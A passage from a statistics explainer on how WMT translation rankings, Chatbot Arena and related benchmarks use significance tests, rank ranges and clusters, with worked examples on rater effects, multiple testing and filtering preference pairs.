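DeepSeek-V3 and the human translation do not differ significantly, but both differ significantly from the entries in second and fifth place, so either could rank third or fourth.

Two entries in the same cluster are not necessarily tied. GPT-4.1 and GemTrans are 7.6 points apart and their rank ranges don't overlap. They share a cluster only because the ranges of the entries between them overlap in a chain, from Claude 4 to UvA-MT to Algharb. The rank ranges therefore give more information than the clusters.

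### When the ranges do not follow the averages

For English to Maasai, where nearly all the translations were bad, the ranges look odd. These are the first nine of 19 entries:

| Position | Entry | Average | Rank range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.8 | 1–1 |
| 2 | Human translation | 9.6 | 2–2 |
| 3 | Claude 4 | 7.7 | 3–3 |
| 4 | AyaExpanse-8B | 6.0 | 4–6 |
| 5 | Llama-4-Maverick | 5.2 | 4–5 |
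| 6 | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 4.8 | 6–6 |
| 7 | AyaExpanse-32B | 3.1 | 7–13 |
| 8 | DeepSeek-V3 | 3.0 | 4–8 |
| 9 | Llama-3.1-8B | 3.0 | 9–13 |

The gap of 0.2 points between first and second place is statistically significant, but the gap of 3 points between AyaExpanse-8B and DeepSeek-V3 is not. DeepSeek-V3 could rank as high as fourth, while AyaExpanse-32B, which has a slightly higher average, could rank no higher than seventh.

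This can happen because the test uses the ranks of the differences, while the average uses their size. Suppose system A scores 2 points lower than B on 18 segments and 40 points higher on two. A's average is 2.2 points higher, but B has the larger rank total, 171 to 39, and the p-value is below 1%. A two-sided test would separate them, and WMT would list A first although the test favors B. Maasai scores may follow a similar pattern, with most near zero and a few high ones raising some averages.

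DeepSeek-V3 also joins the entries from fourth to thirteenth place into one cluster, because its range overlaps those of the entries in places 4 to 6 and that of AyaExpanse-32B. Without it, the cluster would probably have split after Shy-hunyuan-MT. The split would also require the five entries in places 9 to 13 to differ significantly from those higher up, which the published ranges do not show.

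### How WMT drew the lines before 2025

When WMT still ranked systems by comparing their outputs directly, systems could beat one another in a cycle, which is partly why its overview slides call a complete ranking "somewhat bogus". The organizers instead used bootstrapping to estimate a range of ranks for each system. They ranked the systems in 1,000 datasets drawn at random from the collected judgments, dropped each system's 25 best and 25 worst ranks, and grouped systems whose remaining ranges overlapped.

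For direct assessment, WMT moved to the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which pools two systems' scores and ranks them without matching them by segment. According to *NLPStatTest* (2020), the organizers chose it in 2017 because few sentences had human scores for both systems. Matching is worthwhile when possible. If segments vary in difficulty by 15 points and each score has a random error of 20, as in earlier examples, matching gives the same precision with about a third fewer segments, provided that hard segments are equally hard for both systems.

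The rule for clusters was also different. Knowles explains that WMT drew a line below a system only if it was significantly better than every system with a lower score, so a single lower-scoring entry could prevent a line. In the 2020 Chinese-to-English ranking, leaving the human translation out of the clustering produced a new line between the systems Online-A and Online-G.

WMT returned to matched segments in 2024, but it ran a separate signed-rank test for each kind of text because social-media posts made up more than half of the segments. It combined the results by Stouffer's method, which converts each p-value to a *z* value, adds the *z* values and divides the sum by the square root of the number of tests. If four kinds of text each had a *z* of 1, the combined *z* would be 4/2 = 2, which is significant although none of the four is alone. Kocmi reports that a single test on all the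 segments gave almost the same clusters.

Each system's 2024 rank range came from counting its statistically significant wins and losses against the other systems. Among *n* systems, one with *l* losses and *w* wins had a range from *l* + 1 to *n* − *w*. The Czech-to-Ukrainian results show how much the choice of method matters.

| Entry | Average | Published range, 2024 rule | Range by the 2025 rule |
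|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.0 | 1–2 | 1–1 |
| Human translation | 92.7 | 2–2 | 2–2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.6 | 3–3 | 3–3 |
| Unbabel-Tower70B | 92.2 | 3–4 | 4–4 |

The published ranges imply that Claude significantly beat the human translation and Gemini but not fourth-placed Unbabel-Tower70B. WMT put all four entries in one cluster. Under the 2025 rule, the same test results would put each entry in its own cluster, because a range stops at the first significant difference, even if there is a tie beyond it.

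### Many tests at once

Comparing every pair of twenty entries takes 190 tests. If all twenty were equally good, a 5% significance threshold would produce nine or ten significant differences on average. WMT25's procedure does not correct for this. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which would lower it to about 0.026% and make many real differences undetectable.

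False positives affect the clusters less than the rank ranges. One false positive can shorten a rank range, but it seldom creates a cluster boundary by itself, because a boundary requires that no range cross it.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) offers a more careful solution for language models ranked with the Bradley-Terry model. It calculates a confidence interval for the difference between each pair of models, and makes the intervals wide enough that all of them are correct with a chosen probability. When they are, every ordering that follows from them is also correct. For example, the method certifies that a model is among the best five only if the intervals rule out any rank below fifth.

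It also allows for data collection that depends on earlier results, as in the dynamic sampling that WMT planned for 2026. Weak systems would then share fewer segments with the others, so the tests would be least able to separate systems near the bottom of the ranking.

### Segments from the same document

The signed-rank test assumes that segments are independent, but the 85 literary segments in WMT25's English test set came from two chapters of one story. A system that misreads a character's name or gender may repeat the mistake throughout. If the score differences between two systems have a correlation of only 0.1 among segments from the same chapter, the 85 segments provide about as much information as 16 independent ones. The test would then produce p-values that are too small.

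Riley and colleagues avoided this with a permutation test. They randomly swapped the labels of two systems, treating all segments of a document as a unit, and counted how often the relabelled data gave a difference as large as the real one. With two documents there are only four ways to assign the labels, so the p-value can't fall below 50%. A p-value below 5% requires at least six documents.

The choice of documents can change system rankings even without rater error. Lo and Knowles (2023), in *Data Sampling and (In)stability in Machine Translation Evaluation*, replaced human scores with automatic metrics, which always give the same translation the same score. They compared system rankings on the segments that WMT had sampled with rankings on the full test sets. When WMT had sampled whole documents separately for each system, at least two systems changed places in 34 of 43 evaluations, as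 scored by the metric YiSi-1.

Lo and Knowles also simulated a method that takes a passage from each document in proportion to its length and uses the same passages for every system. A typical run changed the order of the systems in 18 of the 43 evaluations. The order changed in 8 of 12 evaluations with both this method and WMT's 2022 method, which already used the same segments for every system. Much of the improvement may therefore come from giving all systems the same segments, as WMT25 did.

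### Significant for these raters

One person supplied all 6,518 ratings for English to Czech. The ranking has clear clusters, perhaps partly because that person applied one standard throughout. The test shows that Gemini's 1.6-point lead is unlikely to be due to chance in which segments the organizers chose, but it can't show whether another rater would agree.

The Japanese results suggest that this matters even with many raters. In the official WMT25 ranking, based on 40 raters, the human translation was alone in first place with 89.2, a statistically significant lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 85.8. When Zouhar and colleagues had other professionals rate some of the same translations for their contrastive ESA experiment, the human translation came between third and fifth in all four settings, behind Gemini and Algharb each time. The experiment also used fewer segments and different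 instructions, so the change of raters may not be the only reason for the different ranking.

Riley and colleagues similarly found in simulations that when a study counted as replicated only if every significant difference was significant again in a second study, the probability of replication was always close to zero. Standardizing each rater's scores raised the stable ranking probability, a less strict measure, especially when raters had unequal workloads or the outputs for a document went to different raters. The gain was often small in well-designed studies, so they recommend standardization only weakly.

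### A tie may mean too little data

Systems in the same cluster may be equally good, or the study may have been too small to separate them. *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2019) describes a re-evaluation of a Chinese-to-English system whose developers had claimed that it matched human translators. When raters scored whole documents, the system appeared to tie with human translations. The paper rejects that conclusion because the sample of documents was too small for the test to detect a difference.

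If each score has a random error of 20 points, a study needs about 250 segments for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap, and about 1,500 for a 2-point gap. Clusters therefore tend to split as organizers collect more ratings. They can also split when the ratings become less noisy. WMT found more clusters in 2024, after it switched to ESA, even though it collected about half as many ratings per system.

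### Rank ranges on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between answers from two language models, combines the votes with a Bradley-Terry model. *MathDuels* (2026), a benchmark in which language models compete on mathematics problems, uses Chatbot Arena's method of showing uncertainty. *MathDuels* recalculates the ratings on 10,000 bootstrap samples to get a 95% interval for each model, then compares the ends of the intervals.

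| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Rank range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1919 | 1856 to 2000 | 1–2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1870 | 1798 to 1975 | 1–3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1737 | 1675 to 1807 | 2–6 |

A model's best rank is one more than the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst rank is the one it would have if every model whose interval overlaps its own were better. GPT-5.4 could be third because its interval overlaps GPT-5.2's by 9 points. Across all 19 models, the range from best to worst rank covered about five ranks on average.

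Comparing intervals this way is stricter than testing a pair directly. If two ratings have independent errors of the same size, their 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the p-value for the difference is below about 0.6%. Some pairs with overlapping intervals would therefore differ significantly in a direct test. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) recommends basing rank intervals on hypothesis tests and argues that intervals for ranks are more useful than intervals for scores.

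*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) attributes another method to Gao and colleagues. This method uses a 95% interval for one model and slightly wider intervals for the others. The resulting range of ranks contains that model's true rank with a probability of about 95%.

All these intervals measure random variation. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched instead for a few votes whose removal would change the ranking. On Chatbot Arena, removing 0.003% of the votes changed which model came first. Random errors would rarely hit those votes, but someone trying to manipulate the ranking could aim for a similar effect. The result also shows how close the top models were.

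Rankings from MT-bench, a smaller benchmark, were more robust. Huang, Shen and colleagues think this is likely because MT-bench used expert raters and carefully written prompts. Rankings based on human votes were not consistently more fragile than those based on AI judges.

### Comparing policies, reward models and judges

WMT's procedure works for several trained policies if all of them answer the same prompts and one rater scores all the answers to a prompt. If raters only pick the better of two answers, there are no score differences to rank, so the developer can count wins instead. With 300 prompts and no ties, one policy needs at least 168 wins for a significant result.

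Such a test compares two particular policies, not the methods that produced them. Retraining the same model with a different random seed can give a better or worse policy. To test a training method, a developer has to repeat the training several times and treat each run as one observation. The 8.81-point gain that Raj reported for Llama 3 8B came from a single run, so its size could partly be due to chance.

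The useful data for comparing two reward models are the pairs that only one of them gets right. RewardBench scores usually appear as single percentages, such as the 94.1% and 93.8% quoted earlier for models from NVIDIA and Skywork. If these were plain accuracies on about 3,000 pairs, the difference would be about nine pairs. Whether that is significant depends on how much the two models' mistakes overlap.

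| Pairs that only the first model gets right | Pairs that only the second gets right | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0.004 |
| 55 | 46 | 0.43 |

Benchmark organizers could settle such cases by publishing each model's result on every pair and adding rank ranges to the leaderboard.

AI judges can be compared in the same way, by counting the items on which only one of them agrees with the human raters. Clusters are also useful when a judge must reproduce a human ranking, because reversing two systems that the human ratings can't separate is not clearly a mistake. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses clusters for this reason when comparing rankings of nine translation systems under different rating conditions. The rank correlation between two of the human rankings averaged 0.74, but its 95% interval ran from 0.54 to 0.91, so the correlation alone was poor evidence.

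### Why significance is a bad filter for preference pairs

A developer might want to keep only training pairs with a significant preference. If *n* raters all choose the same response, the two-sided p-value is

$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

That is 0.25 for three raters and 0.063 for five, so at least six unanimous raters are necessary. Any dissent raises the number.

| Votes for the less popular response | Raters needed | p-value |
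|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.039 |

MultiPref has four judgments per pair and the HelpSteer datasets have at most five, so this filter would discard every pair in them. Even a developer who paid for six judgments per pair would keep mostly easy pairs.

| Share of people who prefer the better-liked response | Chance that six raters are unanimous |
|---|---|
| 95% | 74% |
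| 80% | 26% |
| 70% | 12% |
| 60% | 5% |

Detecting a 70–30 preference with a probability of 80% would take nearly 50 raters for a single pair.

Three unanimous raters give a p-value of 0.25, but this isn't the probability that their label is wrong. If each rater independently picks the better response 80% of the time, and either response was equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds that the label is right are 0.8³ to 0.2³, or 64 to 1. Training combines evidence from thousands of pairs, so no single pair has to be conclusive, and contested pairs can stay in the data with soft labels.
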